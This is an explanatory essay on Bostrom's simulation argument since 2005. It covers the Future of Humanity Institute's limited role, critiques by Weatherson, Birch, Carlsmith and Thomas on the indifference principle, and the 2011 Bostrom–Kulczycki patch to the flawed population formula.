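# The Future of Humanity Institute and Bostrom's simulation argument since 2005

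## What does the simulation argument claim, and what was the Future of Humanity Institute's part in it?

The simulation argument is a philosophical and probabilistic argument about the future of civilisations like ours and our place among them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom circulated it in 2001 and published it in *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2003. From 2005 to 2024 he directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects. The argument predates the institute, which contributed little to it.

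Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of these propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level ever reach a posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations take an interest in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

A civilisation reaches the posthuman stage when it has acquired most of the technology that physical law and its available matter and energy allow. An ancestor simulation is a computer simulation such a civilisation runs of its own history, detailed enough for the people in it to be conscious.

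The first proposition could be true even if humanity does not die out soon, because a species also fails to become posthuman if it stays near our level for a very long time before going extinct, or if its civilisation collapses into primitive societies. The second requires that virtually every posthuman civilisation either lack individuals with both the means and the wish to run ancestor simulations, or have laws that reliably stop them. Bostrom considers what might make civilisations so alike in this respect, such as a shared moral objection to the suffering of simulated people, or a change of tastes among beings who can get pleasure by stimulating their brains directly, but he leaves the question open.

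### The premises and the formula

Bostrom's argument relies on one assumption from the philosophy of mind, substrate-independence, which holds that a computer running the right program could be conscious, as a brain is. He takes this as given, though he grants that it is "not entirely uncontroversial". He needs only a modest version of it, that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the processes of a human brain in fine detail, say at the level of individual synapses. He does not assume that a machine which behaves like a human must have experiences.

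The other premise concerns computing power. Bostrom estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He multiplies this by 100 billion humans, 50 years of life each and 30 million seconds a year, and arrives at 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations for the entire mental history of humankind. For a computer with the mass of a large planet, he takes a rough estimate of 10⁴² operations per second from a working manuscript by Robert Bradbury. He concludes that one such machine could run an ancestor simulation by using less than a millionth of its power for one second. The product is actually closer to 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations, and the top of that range would take about fifteen millionths, but Bostrom allows for errors of several orders of magnitude, so the difference doesn't affect his argument. He counts only the brains because he expects the rest of the world to need far less computation.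 The simulators can leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in what a microscope shows when somebody looks.

The rest is simple algebra. Let p be the fraction of civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, N the average number of ancestor simulations that each posthuman civilisation runs, and H the average number of people who live in a civilisation before that stage. For every H people outside simulations there are then pNH people inside them, and the simulated fraction of all people with human-type experiences is

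f_sim = pNH / (pNH + H) = pN / (pN + 1).

The cancelling of H hides an assumption, which Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki reported and repaired in 2011.

If only 1% of civilisations become posthuman and these run an average of a million ancestor simulations each, pN is 10,000 and f_sim is 10,000/10,001, or about 99.99%. For f_sim to fall to one half, pN must fall to 1, which means an average of 100 simulations per posthuman civilisation if p stays at 1%. That average includes civilisations that run none, so Bostrom splits N into the share of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running simulations and the average number that each interested civilisation runs. If that number is a million, only one posthuman civilisation in 10,000 can be interested if f_sim is to stay at one half. The hardware estimate allows far more than a million simulations, which would reduce that share proportionally.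 The first two propositions therefore need the words "almost no", because a merely small fraction would not be enough to keep f_sim low.

So far the result is about people in general. To reach a conclusion about you, Bostrom needs a rule that connects fractions with credences, a credence being a degree of belief between 0 and 1. He calls it the bland indifference principle: if you know that a fraction x of people with human-type experiences are simulated, and nothing tells you which kind you are, your credence that you are simulated should be x. In symbols,

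Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x.

Bostrom illustrates the principle with a stretch of DNA that x% of the population carries and that has no noticeable effect. Unless you have had your DNA sequenced, you should be x% confident that you carry it, even though carriers and non-carriers lead different lives and have different thoughts. He deliberately limits the principle to uncertainty about which of several observers you are, so it does not require spreading belief evenly over rival theories whenever evidence is lacking. He also distinguishes it from the premise of the doomsday argument, an older argument about how long humanity will last. Under that premise, you should treat yourself as a random sample from everyone who will ever live, even though you know what century it is. The philosopher Brian Weatherson, the first critic to reply at length, was willing to accept the simulation argument up to its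 last step, which relies on Bostrom's principle, but rejected that step.

### Accepting the argument without the hypothesis

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a computer simulation. It corresponds to the third proposition, but the argument does not establish which of the three is true. A person can accept the argument and deny the hypothesis if they expect nearly all civilisations to destroy themselves, or if they think posthumans will have no use for ancestor simulations. But if the argument is sound, nobody can consistently expect our descendants to run great numbers of such simulations and also feel sure of not living in one.

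The philosopher Anthony Brueckner, writing in the journal *Analysis* in 2008, misreported Bostrom as having argued that we should believe we are conscious computer simulations of humans. Bostrom (2009), in *The Simulation Argument: Some Explanations*, replied in the same journal that he had argued no such thing, and added, "In fact, I believe that we are probably not simulated."

Brueckner's note also raised a substantive objection to Bostrom's 2003 suggestion that simulated civilisations might become posthuman and run their own simulations. Brueckner quoted him as writing that they "will" do so (the original word was "may") and took this to be one of Bostrom's reasons for thinking that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people. Brueckner argued that a simulated person cannot create further minds because she only seems to build a computer, like a brain in a vat that hallucinates building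 another brain in a vat.

Bostrom answered with an example from ordinary computing. A virtual machine is a computer that exists as a program on another computer. To run a Java applet, a desktop computer runs a program that behaves like a computer, and that program runs the applet. An applet can itself implement a second virtual machine, and so on, but the one physical device carries out every computation at every level. A simulated woman who writes and runs a program therefore changes what the underlying hardware does, whereas someone who dreams of writing a program produces none. If hers is the right sort of program, conscious people result. This seems correct given substrate-independence, which Brueckner had not challenged, because it would be strange to allow that an emulated brain can be conscious but deny it of an emulation running inside another emulation. The reply won't persuade a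 reader who rejects substrate-independence, but that reader already rejects the first premise of the simulation argument.

Bostrom also pointed out that the computers at the bottom level must do the computing for every level above them. If each simulation needs more computing power because it contains others, the unsimulated civilisation may run fewer, so it is unclear whether simulations within simulations raise the total.

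Bostrom's 2003 paper closes by advising readers to divide their credence "roughly evenly" between the three propositions, which gives the simulation hypothesis about a third. In a newspaper version the same spring, *The Simulation Argument: Why the Probability that You Are Living in a Matrix Is Quite High*, Bostrom (2003) spoke of a "significant probability". He first gave a number of his own in *Why Make a Matrix?*, an essay for a book on the *Matrix* films, where Bostrom (2005) wrote that one might put the probability below 50%, and that "something like 20%" would seem quite reasonable. He repeated the figure to a *New York Times* columnist, and Tierney (2007), in *Our Lives, Controlled From Some Guy's Couch*, quotes him as calling it a "gut feeling, and it's nothing more than that". In his 2009 reply to Brueckner, he wrote "probably not". Most recently, in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*,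 Bostrom (2025) assigns the hypothesis a "substantial probability" and declines to give a number, partly because a number could suggest more precision than he has.

These statements are more consistent than they may seem. A third and a fifth are both compatible with "probably not", and either can be called substantial. The only recorded change is the drop from a third to a fifth, and Bostrom derives neither figure from evidence. The 20% figure has nevertheless entered the literature as his position. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites the *Matrix* essay for it and describes Bostrom as the most extensive defender of a probability of that order. Bostrom defends the three-way disjunction at length, but the number appears in only one sentence of the essay. In the FAQ, he says that many people who accept the argument find it obvious which proposition is true but choose different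 ones, and he thinks many if not all of them are overconfident.

### What the institute added

By Bostrom's account, the argument grew out of his doctoral work on how being an observer should affect one's reasoning and a long-standing curiosity about future technology. For a couple of years he tried a rough version on colleagues over coffee at conferences, who found it "kind of interesting" and changed the subject. He thought of the rigorous version one evening on the way to the gym, while he was a lecturer at Yale. He was still there on 1 December 2001, when he announced to a mailing list in *New website* (Bostrom, 2001) that he had finished the paper and given it its own site. The abstract in that message challenges the expectation that we may one day become posthumans who run ancestor simulations, which it calls a "transhumanist dogma" and the journal version calls a "belief".

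Bostrom's reply to Weatherson appeared in January 2005, also before the institute opened. Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, recounts its history in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 with money from James Martin, initially for three years. It first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, and later mainly on existential risk (the danger that humanity goes extinct or loses its long-term potential) and artificial intelligence. It grew to about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

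In those nineteen years Bostrom published two short papers on the simulation argument from the institute, both in *Analysis*: the reply to Brueckner in 2009 and the repair with Kulczycki in 2011. In the first he thanks his institute colleagues Anders Sandberg, Toby Ord and Rebecca Roache, so people there at least discussed the argument. He also continued to answer critics informally. When the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discussed the argument on his blog, Bostrom wrote to him, and Schwitzgebel published the emails in *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument* (2011). In them, Bostrom pointed out that a few ancestor simulations with billions of inhabitants would contain as many conscious people as billions of simulations with only one each. But he conceded that the simulation hypothesis should make us take outlandish possibilities, some of them close to solipsism, a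 little more seriously.

A third publication, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 technical roadmap for whole brain emulation, is indirectly relevant to the argument. It grew out of a workshop the institute held in May 2007 on emulation, the project of copying the functional structure of a nervous system into software. Bostrom's 2003 estimate assumes that posthumans could simulate brains down to the level of neurons or finer, and the roadmap treats that capability as a research problem. The institute's work on existential risk is also indirectly relevant, since evidence that civilisations rarely survive their own technology would make the first proposition more probable and the other two less so.

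The fullest record of the debate is *The Simulation Argument*, a website that Bostrom started in 2001. A copy archived in December 2008 carries his signature as director of the institute. It gathers popular summaries, scholarly replies, a student's master's thesis, background reading on computing and a list of films and novels, and it introduces a first FAQ with 16 questions. It also lists "Pigs in Cyberspace", a 1993 essay by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which Bostrom says he has since found "a clear premonition of the simulation argument".

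The current site keeps the same plan and adds the later papers, with the brain emulation roadmap among the readings on technical capability. Bostrom comments on several of the critics' papers. Harris, for example, argues that the second proposition is probably true, because a civilisation that may itself be simulated would fear that running simulations could overload the computers it runs on, or provoke whoever controls them into switching it off. Bostrom answers that this fear would have to be nearly universal, because under the formula most people like us could still be simulated even if only a tiny fraction of posthuman civilisations cared more about simulating than about the danger. The comments are useful, but Bostrom is a party to the dispute and also chooses which papers to list, so they are best read alongside the papers themselves.

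The FAQ, which Bostrom revised in 2025, now has 19 questions. In one answer he distinguishes the argument from the old sceptical puzzles about evil demons and brains in vats. Sceptics start from doubt and demand a reason to give it up, whereas he starts by trusting science about what computers could do and argues that we should become more confident that at least one of the three propositions is true. In another answer he applies the same form of reasoning to planets: either almost no civilisations become able to terraform and seed other worlds, or almost none choose to, or we almost certainly live on such a world ourselves. He warns that although the form of reasoning carries over, the empirical premises need checking in each new case.

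Sandberg mentions the simulation argument once in the institute's final report, in the chapter on outreach, where he notes a play and a novel that it inspired. It is missing from the long survey of research topics and from the list of concepts that the institute counted as its legacy. Its age alone cannot explain this, because Sandberg features another of Bostrom's 2003 papers prominently and calls it foundational. That paper, "Astronomical Waste", is about what is lost if humanity never settles the universe, and researchers at the institute built a programme on it. The simulation argument remained Bostrom's own project, which he defended and repaired in response to critics. He writes in the FAQ that it has "clearly influenced" his thinking about humanity's long-term prospects, the institute's central subject. Some of that influence may have reached his colleagues without being recorded in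 the report, which Sandberg himself describes as neither unbiased nor complete.

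## If most people like you were simulated, should you believe that you are?

The last step of the simulation argument goes from a fact about a population to a belief about oneself. Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, grants nearly everything before that step. He starts from The Sims, a computer game in which each player looks after a neighbourhood of simulated people, and supposes that later games will have conscious characters, which he calls Sims. He expects Sims to outnumber humans by far, because he thinks it unlikely that humanity will die out, hit a limit on computing power or lose interest in such games. Bostrom notes that Weatherson here accepts the third proposition, which Bostrom himself does not accept.

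Weatherson denies only that someone who knows all this should think she is probably a Sim.

### Weatherson's four readings

Because Bostrom supports the bland indifference principle with his DNA example, Weatherson takes it to be an instance of a general principle that holds for any property Φ:

Cr(Φ | f_Φ = x) = x,

where f_Φ is the fraction of human-like people who have Φ. He tries out four readings of this on Rat, an imaginary woman who is perfectly rational and otherwise much like us.

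If the formula applies to Rat's present credences about every property, it is false, as Bostrom agrees. Rat may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and also know that she likes them.

Suppose, then, that the formula covers only properties that Rat does not know whether she has. In Weatherson's counterexample, Rat stubbed her toe one evening while listening to bootleg recordings of the Go-Betweens, watching baseball, drinking vodka, rocking in her chair and thinking about Bostrom's argument. Anyone who has had an almost identical experience is a C. Rat knows that she is a C and is nearly certain that nobody else is. Weatherson then defines a *suman* as a human who is a C or a Sim who is not a C. Since almost nobody is a C, the sumans are almost the same people as the Sims, and if more than 90% of people are Sims, then more than 85% are sumans. Rat doesn't know whether she is a Sim,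 so she doesn't know whether she is a suman, and the formula applies to both. It gives her a credence above 0.9 in being a Sim and above 0.85 in being a suman. Her credence in being both must then exceed 0.9 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.75. But a Sim who is a suman is not a C, so Rat's credence that she is a C must be below 0.25, although she knows that she is one.

The natural response is that Rat does know something relevant to whether she is a suman, namely that if she is one, she is one of the human ones. A third reading of the formula therefore excludes any property about which she has this kind of partial knowledge. But it also excludes being a Sim, because Rat knows that if she is a Sim, she is one of the Sims who are Cs. On this reading, the formula is too weak to yield the principle Bostrom needs.

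Weatherson traces the problem to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is *grue* if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue, yet we expect the next ones to be green. Logical form can't explain why we prefer green, since a person who started with grue and a matching term could define green the same way we define grue. We can likewise define a human as a suman who is a C, or a non-suman who is not. A rule that allows "Sim" but excludes "suman" must therefore appeal to something about Rat's evidence.

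The fourth reading applies the formula to Rat's credences before she has any evidence, and adds that all the evidence she later gets is probabilistically independent of whether she is a Sim. Weatherson thinks this may be what Bostrom had in mind. He finds the claim about prior credences reasonable but argues against the claim of independence. Even if each of Rat's experiences is independent of being a Sim, all of them together may not be. When a fair coin is tossed twice, for example, neither result alone bears on whether the two match, but together they settle it. He also suspects a simple fallacy, since having no reason to think that Rat's evidence favours either side is not a reason to think that it favours neither. By the same reasoning, her evidence would be neutral about whether she is a suman, and it can't be neutral about both. If it leaves her credence in being a Sim unchanged, her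 credence in being a suman has to fall from above 0.9 to below 0.15.

He concludes only that someone who is confident of being human, while knowing that most people like her are Sims, breaks no rule of reasoning. He does not claim that she must be confident.

### Bostrom's reply, and what a simulated person can see

Bostrom replied in 2005 that Weatherson had misinterpreted the principle. The simulation argument needs only the narrow claim about being simulated, which includes no claim about sumans, so the counterexample cannot refute it. He also complained that Weatherson had not dealt with the 2003 paper's arguments for the narrow claim.

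Weatherson can still ask what makes being simulated special. But the same construction works against Bostrom's DNA example, where hardly anyone would give up the inference. Suppose that 90% of people carry the inert stretch of DNA, and define a contrived property that belongs to carriers who are not Cs and to non-carriers who are Cs. About 90% of people have this property. Rat can't have a credence of 0.9 in both properties while knowing that she is a C, and it is sensible for her to keep the 0.9 for carrying the DNA. The suman example therefore shows that no purely formal rule can determine when to reason from frequencies. This is a problem for statistical inference in general, and it doesn't show that the inference to being simulated is a bad one.

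In the DNA example, though, biologists can sequence people's DNA and check that carriers and non-carriers don't differ noticeably, whereas nobody has compared simulated people with unsimulated ones. So Weatherson's complaint about independence still stands, and it is strongest when combined with a view about what evidence is.

Externalists about evidence hold that it depends partly on things outside the mind. For them, a person who sees a dagger has different evidence from a person who hallucinates one, even if neither could tell the difference. An unsimulated person sees tables and chairs and a simulated person doesn't, so their evidence differs. Weatherson adds that a philosopher who, like W. V. O. Quine, identifies evidence with the stimulation of our sense organs should say something similar, because a simulated person has no eyes to stimulate. He gave a less technical version of the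 point in a blog post, *Philosophy in the Newspapers* (2004). After four martinis, you may be unable to tell your abilities from what they were after two, but after two you may still have been able to tell that it was safe to walk down the steps. Likewise, even if simulated people can't tell that they are simulated, unsimulated people may be able to tell that they are not.

Bostrom replied that this doesn't help in a world full of simulated people. In *Simulation Expectation*, the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) quotes him as saying that in such a world "illusions are ubiquitous", so that most people go wrong if they take their perceptions at face value. Someone who knows this can't simply trust appearances. Thomas also reports a different answer, from Bostrom and especially from the philosopher David Chalmers, that the inhabitants of a sufficiently rich simulation do have eyeballs,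 because they learned the word "eyeball" from the organs of their own world. On this view, having eyeballs isn't evidence for or against being simulated.

Externalism shows that Bostrom needs an assumption about evidence that he hasn't proved. But it defends the belief that you aren't simulated only if you really aren't. Weatherson accepts this, and wrote under his post that if we are simulations, "all bets are off". He thinks he may rely on being material until somebody gives him a reason to stop, and the dispute is over whether a huge simulated majority would be such a reason.

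Bostrom argues that if most people like you were simulated, you should think that you probably are too. If everyone with our observations were simulated, we could deduce that we were. As the fraction climbs through 90%, 98%, 99% and 99.9%, it is plausible that our credence should climb towards 1 with it. He made this argument in 2003 and repeated it in 2011 in emails to Eric Schwitzgebel. Schwitzgebel objected that the real Napoleon has grounds for believing he is Napoleon that deluded people lack, so he needn't lower his confidence to one in 10,000 on learning that 10,000 deluded people believe the same thing. Bostrom replied that it looks absurd to have a credence of 1 when everyone like you is simulated, but 0 as soon as one person like you is not. He added that if somebody moved a man in and out of a simulation on alternate days without his noticing, and the man bet every day that he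 was outside, he would soon lose a lot of money.

The continuity argument persuades only people who already agree that the evidence is shared. Weatherson's post gives an example that shows why. If 99.999% of conscious beings felt cold and you felt warm, you wouldn't start to doubt that you were warm, and a higher percentage wouldn't change this. Bostrom can exclude this case because people who feel cold don't share your observations, but an externalist will say that simulated people don't share them either. The bets raise the same difficulty. Bostrom argues in his FAQ that if everyone guessed that they were among the early, unsimulated generations, almost everyone would be wrong. That is true, and it is a good reason to choose the other guess as a policy for everyone. An externalist can give Napoleon and the impostors different advice, but it is of little use to anyone who doesn't know which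 of them he is.

The simulation argument differs from the brain-in-a-vat argument because it depends on what proportion of people like us are simulated, and therefore on empirical claims about what computers can do. Bostrom remarks in the FAQ that an infinite universe may well contain a few brains in vats, and that perhaps we shouldn't give exactly zero credence to being one. But as long as such brains are rare compared with brains in skulls, they give us no reason for serious doubt.

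### Birch's charge of selective scepticism

That dependence is where Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, attacks. He sets out three claims:

- Good Evidence: science supports claims about the physical limits of computation.
- Impoverished Evidence: my evidence supports no claim that bears on whether I am simulated, such as the claim that I have two real human hands.
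- Parity of Evidence: I know at least as much about my own constitution as about the limits of computation.

Bostrom relies on Good Evidence to show that posthumans could run vast numbers of simulations. He relies on Impoverished Evidence in the indifference step, because if I can tell that I have physical hands, I shouldn't base my credence that I'm simulated on the fraction of people like me who are. Good Evidence, Impoverished Evidence and Parity can't all be true, and Parity looks hard to deny, since it would be strange to know what a planet-sized computer could do without knowing whether I have hands.

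Birch himself would keep Good Evidence and Parity. The three-way disjunction then still holds, but it no longer implies anything about whether you are simulated. If it did, a person who gives a credence of 0.7 to the first two propositions together would have to give about 0.3 or more to being simulated.

Bostrom answers this kind of objection in the FAQ by arguing that one of the three propositions holds whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are in one, then reality permits simulations and the third proposition is true. If we are not, we can take our evidence about computing at face value, and the original argument applies.

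The answer depends on the wording of the third proposition. In the FAQ, it is that we are almost certainly living in a simulation, which seems to follow in Bostrom's first case, where we are simulated. In the 2003 paper, it is that almost everyone like us is simulated, which does not follow even if we are. Birch suggests why: the real limits of computing might be so tight that our simulators needed a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate one person. Bostrom's two cases therefore establish only that either I am simulated or one of the original three propositions is true.

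Birch argued that this weaker result puts no lower limit on my credence in being simulated. He changed the DNA example to illustrate this. Suppose someone tells me that 60% of people carry the stretch of DNA, but I also learn that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. I then know only that if I am not a carrier, 60% of people are. Birch saw no reason why my credence in being a carrier should be at least 0.6.

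In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter proved that it should, given a premise Birch was willing to grant. The statement "if I am not simulated, the fraction is x" is true in just two kinds of case. Either the fraction is x, and the indifference principle gives me a credence of x in being simulated, or the fraction is something else and I am simulated, in which case my credence is 1. If p is the probability of the fraction being x, given that one of the two cases holds, my overall credence is

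xp + (1 − p),

which is never less than x. Birch conceded that the reasoning was valid and that his paper contained an error. He replied that it left out part of the evidence. In the first kind of case my evidence about the fraction is also accurate, and accurate evidence is much more likely if I am not simulated. Once I take that into account, my credence in being simulated may be lower than x.

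The commenter answered that a rational credence already includes everything one knows, so if the accuracy of my evidence counts against my being simulated, the original indifference principle fails. This seems right. If the indifference principle holds, the two-case answer does meet the charge that the argument undermines itself. Birch's rejoinder is then a reason to doubt the principle, and it is close to Weatherson's reason, that our evidence may not be neutral. Birch notes that Bostrom accepts the principle only as a constraint on credences one has before considering such evidence.

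Birch considers whether Bostrom could instead deny Parity, on the grounds that simulated computers at least show the minimum power of real ones. He rejects this because simulators could make a powerful computer seem possible without building a virtual one, just by giving one observer the right experiences. He does allow an exception, which he takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. In it, two people in the same world have exactly the same experiences, one in a brain and one in a computer, and the first has learned the true laws of physics. Both then have the same evidence and the same true beliefs about physics, but neither knows which of the two he is. Each could doubt that he has hands and still be confident about computers. This works only if the simulation matches the real world completely. If bananas were a different colour in the simulation, someone unsure which person he was would also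 have to doubt the colour of bananas.

It would be enough for Bostrom's purposes if simulated people were as well informed about physics as unsimulated people, but Birch sees no reason to expect that they would be. Ancestor simulations give some reason to expect it, because a civilisation that reconstructs its own past would presumably copy its own physics too. However, a simulated person can't assume that she is in an ancestor simulation.

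### Two rebuilt arguments

Some sympathetic readers also think that the 2003 paper needs more than its indifference principle. 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* introduces one of them, Ben Garfinkel, as a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. Somebody objected on an online forum that we know we are not in any of the simulations our own descendants will run, so the number of those simulations is no evidence about our own situation. Garfinkel answered that the objection is valid against the paper as written and that the FAQ doesn't deal with it adequately. He guessed that a repair was possible but found it surprisingly hard to formulate.

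The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks us to draw a map of the world as we believe it to be, with ourselves in it and the simulations in our future. If a government allowed only simulations of squid people with tentacles, you could look at your arms and see that you weren't one of them. Realistic ancestor simulations differ from this only in degree, because they won't reproduce the exact set of books on your shelf, so you can still find yourself on the map. Yet the books seem a silly reason to be confident that you aren't simulated. If an experimenter copied everything about you except some random specks of light in your visual field, you would hardly cite the specks as proof that you were the original.

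Carlsmith concludes that the argument should concern which maps of the world to take seriously in the first place. If you set your credences before you know anything about your own life, you might learn that a world contains one unsimulated twenty-first century and nine realistic simulations of it, and that a man called Joe owns a particular set of books in one of the ten. Nothing about the books favours any of the ten places, so you should treat all ten as equally likely. If you later find that you are Joe, looking at those books, the proportions stay the same. Anyone who then gives 5% to being the unsimulated Joe in such a world must give 45% to being one of the simulated ones.

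This explains why we may doubt one part of our picture of the world while using another, which Birch had found arbitrary. But it requires Carlsmith to compare whole worlds, whereas Bostrom had applied his principle only to the question of which observer you are, to avoid the paradoxes of spreading belief evenly. For example, if a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, the chance that a side is shorter than half a foot is 1/2 if we spread our belief evenly over lengths and 1/8 if we spread it over volumes. "Similar worlds" may be just as ambiguous. Carlsmith is also wary of his own version because he worries that large numbers can overwhelm any prior judgement. If a kind of world seems ten times less likely than the ordinary one but offers a thousand simulated places for someone with your experiences, it comes out a hundred times more likely overall. One could use such reasoning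 to believe in simulators even if all the scientific evidence suggested that simulations were impossible.

Thomas, who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, keeps an indifference principle and changes the empirical premise. Bostrom's argument for a high credence that we are simulated requires evidence that simulated people actually outnumber the others, and it is hard to see how we could have this evidence if we may be simulated ourselves. Thomas instead asks what ratio of simulated to unsimulated people we should expect if we are not simulated, counting only those who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. In that case our evidence about computers is reliable, so Birch's conflict doesn't arise.

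Suppose that, if you are not simulated, there is a 0.9 probability that no people like you are simulated and a 0.1 probability that there are 100 simulated people like you for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. You are nine times as likely to be unsimulated in a world without simulations as to be unsimulated in a world with them. By the indifference principle, you are 100 times as likely to be simulated in a world with simulations as to be unsimulated in one. The probabilities of these three possibilities are therefore in proportion to 9, 1 and 100, so the odds that you are simulated are 100 to 10, or 10 to 1. Thomas proves that, in general, the odds are at least as high as the expected ratio, provided that the rest of your evidence is irrelevant. A small chance of an enormous number of simulations is therefore enough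 to make the odds high, which goes well beyond Bostrom's own conclusion.

Carlsmith objected that an earlier version accepts the lesson of the simulation argument and then ignores it. His objection depends on what the 0.1 measures. If it is your credence in a world with simulations before you suppose anything about yourself, then indifference divides it evenly among 100 simulated places and one unsimulated one. You then give only about 0.001 to being unsimulated in a world with simulations, and 0.9 to being unsimulated in a world without them. The expected ratio, given that you are not simulated, drops to about 0.11, and the odds that you are simulated drop to 0.11 to 1. Thomas's theorem holds with either set of numbers. Whether the conclusion is startling depends on whether we can use our ordinary forecasts about the future as forecasts of what to expect if we are unsimulated, as Thomas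 holds, or need to revise them once we see what they imply.

The condition that the rest of your evidence is irrelevant brings back Weatherson's objection, and Thomas treats it as the most interesting one. We ordinarily say we know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless. Few simulated worlds would be like that, because simulating a small inhabited region and faking the rest takes less computation. If we count only people in vast and mostly lifeless worlds, the expected ratio falls. If we count everybody, our knowledge of the universe is extra evidence that we are not simulated. Thomas suggests that we may know only how the universe appears, or that the high expected ratio might itself prevent us from knowing more, but admits to having no compelling argument for the second suggestion.

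Other evidence might matter too. Wolfgang Schwarz, in a 2026 blog post, argues that most programs that produced simulated people would give them poorer and more chaotic experiences than ours. One objection is that simulators would want coherent experiences. Schwarz replies that we can't assume anything about their aims, or even that anyone is running the programs. This is a fair point about simulations in general, but it has less force against Bostrom, who starts from civilisations like ours and asks what their descendants would build. Simulators might also prefer eventful lives, which would make a dull life slight evidence that you aren't simulated. Thomas quotes Bostrom as saying in 2005 that such considerations are "at best weak and speculative", though in the FAQ Bostrom allows that very prominent people could have an additional reason to suspect that they are simulated.

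Bostrom has said that discovering a laboratory that runs simulated worlds should make us confident that we are simulated ourselves, but Thomas disagrees. Suppose an unsimulated civilisation runs 100 simulated worlds, each of these runs 100 more, and those run none. About 99% of all the worlds then contain no simulations, so people who find simulations in their world learn that they are not in that majority.

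## What was the mathematical error in the 2003 paper, and do the two repairs work?

The formula for f_sim in the 2003 paper is wrong, but nobody reported the mistake for eight years. Weatherson accepted the formula and disputed only what a person should conclude from it. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki, a mathematician at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, described the mistake in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011) and offered two repairs. They consider either one sufficient.

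### Why H does not cancel

In 2003 Bostrom used H, the average population of a civilisation before the posthuman stage, to count people both inside and outside simulations, so it cancelled. But an ancestor simulation replays the history of the civilisation that runs it. The people inside simulations should therefore be counted with the average population of the histories that somebody actually simulates, which we can call H_sim. The correct formula is

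f_sim = pN·H_sim / (pN·H_sim + H),

and it reduces to Bostrom's pN/(pN + 1) only if H_sim equals H.

Bostrom and Kulczycki illustrate the difference with a universe in which only two civilisations ever exist. One consists of H₁ people and dies out. The other becomes posthuman after H₂ people have lived in it, and then runs N simulations of its past. Half of all civilisations become posthuman, so p is 1/2 and the 2003 formula gives N/(N + 2). Counting the people directly gives

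N·H₂ / (H₁ + H₂ + N·H₂).

Suppose H₁ is 10¹⁶, H₂ is 10¹¹ (about the number of humans born so far) and N is 1,000. The 2003 formula gives 1,000/1,002, or 99.8%. But the simulations contain only 10¹⁴ people, and a hundred times as many lived in the civilisation that died out, so the true fraction is about 1%.

All three of Bostrom's propositions are false in this hypothetical universe. Half of the civilisations become posthuman and each of those runs a thousand ancestor simulations, yet 99% of people are unsimulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki also describe a more extreme case, in which many civilisations run simulations and a single huge one doesn't. If 99 civilisations of 10¹¹ people each run 1,000 simulations, and one civilisation of 10¹⁸ people dies out, then 99% of civilisations become posthuman and about 99% of people are still unsimulated.

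The 2003 formula can also give too low a value for f_sim. This would happen if most of the civilisations that fail destroyed themselves early, because they would have had less time to accumulate people. The error threatens the argument only if the civilisations that never run simulations are far more populous than the ones that do. The most likely candidates are species that stay near our level for an extremely long time, a possibility Bostrom had already allowed for under his first proposition.

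### Assuming that populations are not too different

In the first repair, Bostrom and Kulczycki rule out such cases by assuming that the number of people who live before the posthuman stage does not differ by an "astronomically large factor" between civilisations that run a significant number of simulations and those that never do.

Their appendix shows how this works. Call a civilisation a simulator if it runs at least N ancestor simulations, and let R be the average population of the non-simulators divided by the average population of the simulators, counting only people who live before the posthuman stage. If there are m non-simulators for every simulator, then

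f_sim ≥ N / (N + 1 + mR).

The N in the numerator stands for the simulated copies of a simulator's population. In the denominator, the 1 stands for its unsimulated population and mR for everybody in the non-simulating civilisations. The appendix assumes that R is at most N/1,000,000, which gives

f_sim ≥ 1 / (1 + 1/N + m/1,000,000).

If f_sim is at least 99%, the third proposition is true and there is nothing left to prove. If it is below 99%, then 1/N + m/1,000,000 must exceed 1/99, so

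m > 1,000,000 × (1/99 − 1/N).

Provided that N is at least 9,900, the bracket is at least 1/100, so there are more than 10,000 non-simulators for every simulator.

Some of these non-simulators may be posthuman civilisations that choose to run few simulations or none. If there are at least 100 such civilisations for every simulator, then fewer than 1% of posthuman civilisations are simulators, and the second proposition is true. If there are fewer than 100, then more than 9,900 out of every 10,001 civilisations, or about 99%, never become posthuman, and the first proposition is true.

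In the universe with two civilisations, R is about 100,000. When N was 1,000, the assumption required R to be at most 0.001, so it failed. If the posthuman civilisation instead runs 10¹² simulations, the limit on R rises to a million and the assumption holds. The simulations then contain 10²³ people, compared with about 10¹⁶ outside, so only one person in ten million is unsimulated.

To argue that the assumption is plausible, Bostrom and Kulczycki consider simulators that each have about 100 billion people before becoming posthuman. R would then exceed a million only if the average non-simulator had more than 10¹⁷ people. A world with a constant population of 20 billion would take five million generations, or about 100 million years, to produce that many, and they think this is ample time for a species like ours to go extinct or become posthuman. This is reasonable for typical civilisations,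 but the proof depends on averages, which a few enormous civilisations can raise a great deal. Even so, a world that kept 20 billion people for a billion years would produce only 10¹⁸. If every non-simulator were like that, R would be ten million, and about 10¹³ simulations per simulator would be enough to offset it.

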